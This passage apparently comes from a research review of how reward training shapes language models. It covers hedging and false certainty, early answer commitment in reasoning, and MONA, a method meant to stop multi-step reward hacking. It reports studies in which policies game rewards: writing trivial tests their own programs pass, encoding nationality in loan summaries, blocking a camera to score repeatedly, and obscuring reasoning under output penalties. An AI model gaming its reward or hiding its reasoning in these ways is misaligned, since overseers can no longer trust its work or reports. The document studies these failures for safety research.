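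After RLHF, selective truths did more harm than vague wording in the shopping test. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading wording worsened customers' purchases. Selective truths did nearly twice as much harm after RLHF as before, while vague wording, or "weasel words", did a little harm before RLHF and no detectable harm afterwards.

One way to judge hedges is to check whether they accompany mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2% of the time, so the hedges carried some information, but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead check whether the expressed doubt matches the model's own, which they estimate by sampling several responses and measuring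 how far they agree. By this standard, a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer should sound sure, though by the first standard it should hedge.

Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning only to train a model to assign each sentence a numerical confidence. A separate model then rewrites the response, adding hedges to match. They kept the steps separate partly because reinforcement learning tends to make outputs repetitive, and the usual measures of how faithfully a response expresses doubt don't penalise repeating the same hedge. A policy rewarded directly for hedging could therefore end up repeating one stock phrase. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found about twice as many markers of performed hesitancy in machine-written texts as in human ones, but it did not compare models before and after training, so the cause is unclear.

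### Rewards for certainty and for saying less

Rubrics can discourage warranted doubt by awarding points for a definite answer. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, collected 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. They asked eleven language models to write scoring rubrics for these tasks. Another model read each rubric and tried to write a high-scoring answer, which a judge compared with an honest answer. A rubric failed if the model's answer made a claim the evidence didn't support and still scored at least as well as the honest one.

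One task asked for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials of whether the drug prevents infection, and gave no such probability. The generated rubric gave 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for expressing no uncertainty, and 20 for stating 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the evidence did not support any figure, scored 36.

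On the 150 tasks that all eleven models attempted, 8–26% of rubrics failed, depending on the model that wrote them. A checking model decided whether each answer went beyond the evidence, and the failure rate depended heavily on its setup. Changing only the checker, with the same answers and scores, raised the failure rate on one set of 45 rubrics from 33.3% to 75.6%.

The tasks were partly to blame. The ivermectin question asked for one percentage and no hedging, so the rubric was partly repeating the user's request. Qin and colleagues also did not train a policy on these rubrics. Their attacker could read the criteria and plan around them, whereas a policy in training would have to find such answers by chance. The results show that such rubrics would reward false certainty, but they don't show how quickly a policy would learn it.

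A reward can also penalise unsupported claims so heavily that the policy writes less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used GRPO to train two models on long-form questions. In one version, a response earned 1 if the supplied text or reliable general knowledge supported every sentence, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Fully supported responses | Coverage of expected points | Factual claims per response |
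|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.4% before, 41.2% after | 0.459 before, 0.334 after | 16.0 before, 11.7 after |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 20.6% before, 51.2% after | 0.364 before, 0.163 after | 19.4 before, 8.6 after |

A model can easily earn this reward more often by leaving things out. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a response with 16 claims is fully supported 19% of the time, and one with 8 claims 43% of the time. By the same calculation, making fewer claims without making each one more reliable would have raised Qwen's rate from 21% to about 32%, and the DeepSeek model's from 21% to about 50%. Omission could therefore explain about half of Qwen's improvement and nearly all of the DeepSeek model's. These estimates are rough because real claims vary in reliability and are not independent.

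Saying less differs from hedging because the remaining claims may sound just as certain as before. It has a similar cause, though, since this reward penalises mistakes but not omissions. When Wang, Yang and colleagues also rewarded coverage and relevance, Qwen's responses averaged 24.9 claims and 27.3% of the responses were fully supported, still a better result than before training. When they rewarded coverage alone, the average rose to 36.0 claims and the share of fully supported responses fell to 9.7%.

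### Where the hedges fall

No published study appears to record where hedges occur in a model's responses both before and after training with a reward. Most of the evidence above concerns final answers or complete responses. RLCR's confidence estimate comes after the reasoning and the answer, so RLCR's success is not evidence about how a reward affects openings.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues come close to such a comparison. They counted expressions of doubt, including hedges, admissions of missing knowledge and self-corrections, in a model's reasoning on AIME 2025 before and after GRPO with a correctness reward. GRPO markedly reduced self-correction. But they did not measure where in the reasoning these expressions occurred.

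*Wrong with Confidence* counted how often finished models gave a warning before answering. Some of its questions left out information needed to identify what they were about. Of 471 attempts to answer such questions, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information before answering. The count didn't include earlier versions of the models, so it doesn't show that training removed these warnings.

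*CALIBER* provides the most direct evidence that a reward can train a model to express doubt at the very start of a response. Its models state their confidence once before they reason and again after they answer. The reward for the first number depends on how close that number is to the share of correct answers among all the responses to the same prompt, while the reward for the second depends on whether that particular answer is correct.

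At first, the opening number was hard to train with this reward. Suppose half the responses in a group are right, and two of them open with confidences of 0.6 and 0.7. Their rewards for that number are 0.99 and 0.96, which differ by only 0.03, while a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one. GRPO adds the rewards together, so the difference between right and wrong answers dominates. The opening numbers collapsed to a handful of values early in training and never recovered. Finlay and colleagues solved this by first training the opening number without the correctness reward, for 400 of the 500 steps with the smaller model and 100 with the larger one.

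They also tested a method in which the model states its confidence only at the start. With their 30-billion-parameter model, the calibration error on maths was just 0.023. But the stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 50.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. The model had probably learned to state roughly its average accuracy whatever the question. Estimating confidence at the start is also harder because the model hasn't yet seen its own attempt. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was usually better calibrated, though only modestly.

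In these experiments, the researchers required the number to come first, so the reward could change its value but not its position. No one has yet tested whether a policy that can place its hedges anywhere would learn to open with them.

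## Whether reasoning models settle on an answer early

CALIBER's models had to state their confidence before they reasoned. A model's answer might also be fixed before it reasons, even if nothing in the text shows this. Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers usually train them with outcome rewards. If such a model settles on an answer in its first few sentences, those sentences commit the rest of the response to that answer, but the reasoning can't improve the answer if the model settles on it before writing anything.

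An outcome reward may or may not discourage a model from settling on an answer early. If reasoning raises the model's accuracy on a question from 40% to 80%, a correctness reward favours keeping the answer open until the reasoning is done. But if the model is right 95% of the time with or without reasoning, committing early earns the same expected reward as waiting. Once the answer is settled, every later token has a true advantage of zero, like the arguments that followed "Answer B" in the experiment on persuasive wrong answers. The reward would then create no pressure to remove an early commitment or to make the reasoning after it useful.

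### Reading, forcing and steering an answer

*Probing* looks for the answer in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes at each token. Researchers record the activations at some point in many responses and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict each response's final answer from them. If the probe also works on new responses, the activations at that point carry information about the answer. In *forced early answering*, researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, as in the experiment on praise and agreement. Here researchers use a direction that points from one choice to another and check whether the model switches.

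Probes and forced answers can detect a preference that the model has not yet committed to. If reasoning changes a model's initial preference one time in five, a probe could correctly predict the final answer 80% of the time before the reasoning starts, yet the reasoning would still matter. Steering tests whether the preference influences the answer, but it tests early influence only if researchers confine it to the early tokens.

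### Recall questions and harder ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level science. They used probes, forced answers and a text monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

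On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy grew over a response. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the two benchmarks was smaller, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

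One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe at first gave the highest probability to an answer that was right for Python 2. When the model's reasoning turned to the differences in Python 3, the text and the probe's prediction both switched to another answer.

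The researchers also counted turning points, where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Turning points made up 2.0% of steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others, so they seem to partly reflect real uncertainty. However, they did not reliably occur close to shifts in the probe's confidence, and which came first differed between models and datasets.

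Even on hard questions, much of the reasoning came after the probe could decode the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 80% confident saved half the tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of the accuracy. Boppana and colleagues suggest that an outcome reward encourages relevant reasoning but not brevity or an early statement of the answer. This fits the argument about zero advantage, but they did not test versions of the models from before reinforcement learning. A model that has already learned a fact could settle on the answer early without any reward for reasoning.

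### Choosing a tool before reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a simpler choice, whether to call an external tool such as a weather service. They trained probes to predict this choice from activations just before the first reasoning token in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. It fell early in the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end.

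The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool, with 100 test cases for each direction. According to their abstract, the steering flipped the choice in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The detailed results at full steering strength range from 11% to 79%.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
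| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The reasoning often justified the new choice. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not. After steering, it treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to describe 58 of the 62 tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it.

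A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so the effect was specific to tool calls. But the researchers found the tool-call direction before the reasoning and applied it throughout the response. The flips therefore show that the direction influences the choice, not that the model had chosen before it began to reason. Steering also flipped Qwen3-4B's choices less often with reasoning switched off (18% and 29% on When2Call), as one would expect if part of the effect built up during the reasoning.

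The early probe may also have detected a property of the request rather than a decision. In half of the BFCL benchmark's design, no available tool matches the request, so a probe could predict the choice well by detecting the mismatch. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, controlled for this in a similar task, where Qwen3-8B decided whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Their probe had an AUC of 0.664 before the reasoning, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text, and 0.976 after the reasoning. When they fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning, its decision was readable from the prompt, with an AUC of 0.997. So whether an act-or-wait decision is readable early depends on the task and on the model's training.

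### Models not trained to reason

Early answers also appear in models without special training in reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. Just before the reasoning, probes predicted the model's answer with an AUC above 0.9 in most cases. The exception was logical deduction, where the AUC was 0.69 to 0.88 and reasoning improved accuracy most.

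When the researchers then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a planted mistake, the models changed 52–78% of their answers about anachronisms, a task on which probes could read the early answer almost perfectly. So the reasoning can still change an answer that was readable before it began.

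Steering towards the opposite answer flipped more answers than steering in a random direction of equal strength. Some models gave a false premise that fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct premises but a conclusion that did not follow. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, a judge model classified 54% as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, so strong steering often just damaged the reasoning. As in the tool experiment, the researchers steered at every token, including the answer.

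Cox and colleagues tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Probes were considerably weaker on it than on the other models for every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. They speculate that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because GPT-OSS 20B also differs from the other models in its design and original training data. Esakkiraja and colleagues had left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because they thought its design called for a different technique, but they successfully steered two other reasoning models.

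### A probe that reads the next option mentioned

A model has to name options to compare them, and just before it writes each name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may therefore detect the option the model is about to mention rather than an answer it has settled on.

As a control, they trained two probes of the same kind at the same position, one to predict the next option the model would mention and one to predict its final answer. They chose positions just before the model first named a wrong option, when it had not yet named the right one. They used only responses that ended with the right answer, so the two targets always differed. The main task, DecisionDepth, is a set of artificial puzzles whose surface text gives no clue to the answer.

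| Model on DecisionDepth | Next option mentioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (chance 23.4%) | 22.1% (chance 18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (chance 24.4%) | 24.0% (chance 19.2%) |

Here the activations showed what the model was about to write but almost nothing about the answer it would eventually reach. In Qwen3.5-4B's conclusions, the probe for the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote that answer, and right 85.7% of the time one token before. To check that the probe could have detected an early answer, the researchers added an artificial answer signal to the activations. The probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength, but it might still miss a natural signal that was fainter or took another form.

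Han and colleagues also looked for early answers to MMLU questions in a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. By the end, it was right 91.5% of the time. The low early accuracy is a weak challenge to *Reasoning Theater*, because this probe read only the latest 64 tokens, whereas the original probe could use everything written so far. A third of the responses also gave no answer within the length limit, and one of the study's controls failed in this setting. Boppana and colleagues had also found that answers were harder to read early in smaller models.

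When Han and colleagues used probes that read the entire reasoning so far, the result reversed. In Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23 points. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40 points even before the model had named any option. On questions the model got wrong, this probe usually predicted the model's answer rather than the correct one.

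The two settings differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. An attempt at a matched comparison failed because some of the probes did not train properly. The critique therefore doesn't undermine the finding that MMLU answers are readable early, but it is a reason not to treat readability as a decision, especially when a model is working through options one by one.

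An exploratory test suggests that a model can mention an option without committing to it. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one option on DecisionDepth, the researchers replaced its activations with those from before it named another. The model then named that other option in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing.

### Errors in the first written step

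Whole passages of reasoning can more strongly constrain what a model writes next. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses to each of 60 AIME problems from Qwen3-8B and from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They defined the first step as everything up to the first "Alternatively", which can be far longer than an opening sentence. To judge a first step, they ended the reasoning there and checked the answer the model then gave.

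When that early answer was wrong, the distilled model's final accuracy was 40% lower on average. Problem difficulty could explain part of this, since a hard problem makes both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong. When the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, the drop was 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest, but each group still covered a wide range of difficulty.

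They also ran an experiment that controlled the first step. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and placed the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it remained in the working. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

| Model | Final accuracy after correct first step | Final accuracy after altered first step |
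|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B model | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

Early text can commit a model to a wrong answer, even when the text then invites an alternative. But the first step in this experiment was an almost complete solution, so it is unsurprising that the models relied on it. Because the experiment altered only the first step, it can't show that a mistake there does more harm than the same mistake later. On a benchmark that the researchers built from flawed first steps, eight reasoning models lost at most 11.4% of their performance. The size of the effect seems to depend on the kind of mistake the model has to overcome.

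The researchers used this early commitment to save computation. They generated 64 first steps of 512 tokens each, scored them with a reward model for reasoning steps, and completed only the most promising ones. This cut computation by up to 70% without lowering accuracy. None of these tests shows where the dependence came from, because the researchers did not compare the models with earlier versions. The distilled model had learned its reasoning by imitation, so a reward for its own answers could not have directly caused the dependence.

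### Preparing for later tokens without a reward

Ordinary next-token training can already make a model prepare for later tokens. When a model predicts a token, it reads activations from earlier positions, so training on that prediction also adjusts the computation at those positions. This can make them produce information that is useless for the next token but useful later. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this *pre-caching*. The alternative is *breadcrumbs*, where the information that helps with the next token also happens to help later.

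To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the researchers trained models *myopically*. A myopic model can still use activations from earlier positions, but errors at later positions don't send a training signal back to them. Each position learns only to predict its own next token, so any information it computes that helps later positions is a breadcrumb, a by-product of that prediction. If ordinary training produces a better model, the difference in performance measures how much pre-caching helps.

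The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers, and at some positions it must output a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten. This is easy if the model calculates each sine when the number first appears, but doing so doesn't help with the output at that position. When 30% of positions required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero. Probes also detected the sines in the ordinary model's activations before they were needed.

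On natural text, preparation mattered much less. A small model with GPT-2's design had a prediction loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested (2.8 billion parameters).

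Preparing useful information is different from choosing an answer. Even so, these results mean that signs of planning in a reasoning model are not evidence that an outcome reward caused them. Myopic training of this kind cuts the path through the activations and involves no reward, so it also differs from blocking a later reward from reaching earlier steps.

### The same model before and after training

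To test the effect of an outcome reward, researchers would need the same model before and after training, and ideally a third version trained for equally long without that reward. They would fit new probes to each version, compare them with a text-only classifier, and include a probe for the next option mentioned. They would also make each version answer early and limit any steering to the first tokens. To test the effect of the written opening, they could have each version continue from its own openings and from the other version's. If training had strengthened early commitment, the model's final answer would depend more on the opening after training than before.

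They would also have to measure position in tokens, not only as a fraction of the response. Suppose a model settles on its answer after 200 tokens both before and after training, while its responses grow from 400 tokens to 2,000. The answer would seem to move from halfway through the response to a tenth of the way, although the model settles no sooner. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a change that could have this effect. During reinforcement learning, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the right answer first appeared.

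Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, come closest to the required comparison. They trained instruction-tuned models on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for the final answer alone. Before and after training, they cut the reasoning at every token and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to its eventual answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens. Their score for the causal importance of reasoning is

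$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between giving and not giving that answer at the two points. The score is near zero if the answer is as likely at the start of the reasoning as at the end.

With Qwen2.5-3B, the score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, this worked about as well as training with reasoning. On the others, training with reasoning did better by 18 points. This matches the argument from advantages that a correctness reward makes a model use its reasoning only where doing so increases the reward.

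The score also rose or fell under the same outcome reward, depending on how the model reasoned before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. Without this step, the average score fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning. With 64 examples to imitate per run, it rose to about 0.4. Adding a reward for the score itself also raised it without reducing accuracy.

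A low score does not always mean an early decision, because a model that stays equally unsure throughout would also score near zero. The measure also does not separate the first sentence from the rest of the reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning tended to matter more on tasks where it had grown longer, so padding after the answer is unlikely to explain most of the falls in score. On some tasks, the reasoning had instead shrunk to a vague plan, and the model could apparently solve these without writing out the steps.

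Other before-and-after comparisons are less direct. *RFEval* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models' stated reasoning less faithful to their answers, but it does not measure when they settle on an answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested the public versions of OLMo-2-7B from each stage of training. A probe for facts the model had to track in its prompt improved from 78.7% to 95.3% after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. These facts became easier to decode mainly during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, though they are not final answers.

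Mendi and Bent probed the timing of a decision before and after GRPO. Training with a correctness reward left the timing almost unchanged, and the choice to speak or stay silent still became readable only during the reasoning. But training had hardly changed the model's performance either, partly because all the sampled responses to a prompt often made the same choice, which gave GRPO no training signal. Qwen3-8B could also already reason before the experiment, so any effect of its earlier training was present in both versions.

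## Training that stops later reward from reaching earlier steps

One way to test whether later reward changes a model's early choices is to train the model without letting that reward affect earlier steps. This is more direct than comparing the model before and after training, which shows only whether the choices changed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran this test in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), using models that work in several steps. Training adjusts each step using only its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step looks for what follows.

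Researchers designed MONA as a safety method. A policy trained on its total reward can learn plans in which an early step looks harmless but makes a later reward easier to earn in a way the designers didn't want. Developers usually respond by changing the reward, which only works if they notice the behaviour. MONA removes the incentive for these plans even if nobody can recognise them.

### The two objectives

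A step in MONA is an action or a turn, such as writing a set of tests or sending one message in a conversation. In situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Bigr]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward for a step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The second term is the reward expected from all later steps. MONA replaces it with the overseer's approval, $r^A$, and favours the action that maximises

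$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the same immediate reward as before.

The change to the training algorithm is small. The policy still completes the whole task, but the algorithm then splits the record into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and applies an ordinary policy-gradient update. All the tokens within a step still share that step's reward.

This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero between steps, so a single reward at the end would train only the last step. The overseer's approval trains the earlier steps, but it has to come from the overseer's prediction. If the overseer waited to see how the task turned out, the approval would carry the later reward back to the earlier step.

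### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash), both methods got the same rewards, so they differed only in whether later reward reached earlier steps.

In the first environment, the policy wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of the policy's own tests it passed. Ordinary training taught the policy to write tests that were easy to pass. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The policy trained with MONA earned less reward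 but wrote better programs. Each method had ten training runs.

The earlier step had apparently begun to change before the exploit showed up in the scores. After 300 to 400 updates, both policies were writing reasonable programs. But on a problem about capitalising words, the ordinarily trained policy tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA policy also tested whole sentences. The researchers selected this single example, so it is only suggestive.

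In the second environment, the policy summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary, which was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A decision earned +1 if it matched and −1 if it did not, so a policy that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly this level, and ordinary training exceeded it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the reward fell sharply for the ordinarily trained policy but not for the MONA policy. Under ordinary training, the tone of the summary depended on nationality.

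Of the three environments, this one most resembles an opening that earns reward through later tokens, because the summary's tone affected reward only through the decision that followed. To see how it did so, the researchers gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the copy earned nearly as much reward from them as the policy did, so the summaries would have swayed a model that had not adapted to them. By the end, the copy earned only about half as much as the policy, because the policy had also learned to make better use of its own summaries.

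The immediate reward for the summary had surprisingly little effect. It was meant to penalise any mention of nationality, but when the researchers accidentally reversed its sign in one experiment and rewarded such mentions, the results hardly changed. The researchers think earlier safety training had made the model so unlikely to mention nationality that it rarely received the reward for doing so.

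The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can score more than once. The policies were lookup tables and small networks, not language models. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, while MONA taught it to push in one box and stop. In one experiment, training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the habit, so it did more than keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

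### Planning as far as the overseer can see

The drawback of MONA is that the policy learns to prepare for later steps only where the overseer sees the benefit. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably have given it a low score, and MONA would have discouraged it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such a move because the eventual win rewards it.

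A policy trained with MONA can somewhat exceed the overseer's own skill. Suppose the approval for an action is the reward that an expert would expect to earn from there on. The researchers prove that the best policy under MONA then does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best next action by the expert's estimates, even if the expert would have picked another. If the estimates come from a perfect policy, MONA's policy is perfect too.

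In Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied the accuracy of the overseer's estimates and the number of steps over which the agent maximised reward (its horizon). With accurate estimates, the agent behaved as intended when it optimised one step at a time. With noisy estimates, it needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent could use a longer horizon before it learned to block the camera.

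The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most exploits. *MONA* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, and the method has had little follow-up. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the method as one strand of their team's research at Google DeepMind and report no new experiments with it.

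Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested using a trained model as the overseer. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to the exploit. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The table compares his best run with the original researchers' released results.

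| Training in Camera Dropbox | Exploited the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, accurate overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, trained overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The trained overseer prevented the exploit, but the agent also usually failed at the task. This result may be weak evidence about MONA, because the run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to exploit anything. His overseer also had to learn what the exploit looked like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise it.

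### Blocking credit and sharpening it

MONA and exact token credit both give an early step its own training signal, but only MONA changes the incentive. Exact credit rewards the step for everything it adds to the final reward, so the best policy stays the same, whereas MONA leaves out any part of that contribution the overseer did not foresee.

An invented version of the programming task shows the difference. Suppose the policy writes easy tests half the time and thorough ones the other half, and both earn 0.1 for correctness. The program that follows earns 0.9 after easy tests and 0.5 after thorough ones, so the total reward is 1.0 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones, for an average of 0.8.

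| Credit for the test-writing step | Advantage of easy tests | Advantage of thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| One total for all steps, on average | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Exact credit | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| MONA, overseer ignores coverage | 0 | 0 |
| MONA, overseer adds 0.05 for coverage | −0.025 | +0.025 |

With exact credit, the policy would learn faster to write easy tests, because the signal has less noise. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't favour easy tests, and a small amount of approval for coverage is enough to favour thorough ones. If the overseer ignores coverage, though, the choice between easy and thorough tests can still drift by chance.

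In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring a step by what followed it, as some methods for maths do. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval score. The dependence on nationality came back, because the policy learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy. Training each step separately therefore doesn't stop later reward from reaching earlier steps if a step's score depends on what actually happened next.

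Most research on models that act over many turns aims to pass later reward back more accurately. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MT-GRPO, which gives early turns their own reward and part of the outcome reward. *VETTA* (2026) estimates values for both turns and tokens and combines them in one update. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 84.9% of Sokoban's box-pushing puzzles when reward was sparse. An early move in a puzzle with a reliable score should get credit for the success it leads to, but MONA is intended for tasks whose final score the designers don't trust.

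### Treating an opening sentence as a step

Applying MONA to the first sentence of a response is an extrapolation, because MONA's steps are whole actions or turns. In a conversation, the natural step is a complete response, and the opening still receives credit for everything that follows within that response. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy within a single response.

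To use the method on openings, a researcher would have to treat the first sentence as a separate step and have an overseer rate it before reading the rest. In the nearest precedent, Uesato and colleagues trained models step by step on maths problems, but they did not examine how solutions began.

In the confident-or-plain example, the confident opening gained by making the judge more lenient. If the opening were a separate step, the judge's final approval could no longer reinforce it. An overseer who cared only about accuracy would rate the two openings equally, so neither would gain. But if the overseer found confidence reassuring, they would rate the confident opening higher, and training would reinforce it again. MONA leaves this incentive in place, since a policy can always gain by making a single step look better than it is.

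Useful openings would also depend on how well the overseer could predict what follows them. In the same example, "Let me check" raised accuracy only because of what the policy wrote next. An overseer who saw only those three words would have to guess whether real checking would follow. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, and a first sentence may be too small to judge at all.

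### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

Training on the rest of a response can change its opening even if no later reward is credited to the opening. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) studied a closely related effect. The policies wrote reasoning first and then an output for the user. The reward included a penalty for something in the output, computed from the output alone, and the paper examined what happened to the reasoning.

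The policy gradient shows how the penalty reaches the reasoning. Call the prompt $x$, the reasoning $z$, the output $o$, and the penalty $P(o)$. Since log-probabilities add up over a response, the penalty's contribution to the gradient splits into two terms:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(o)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(o)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)\bigr]$$

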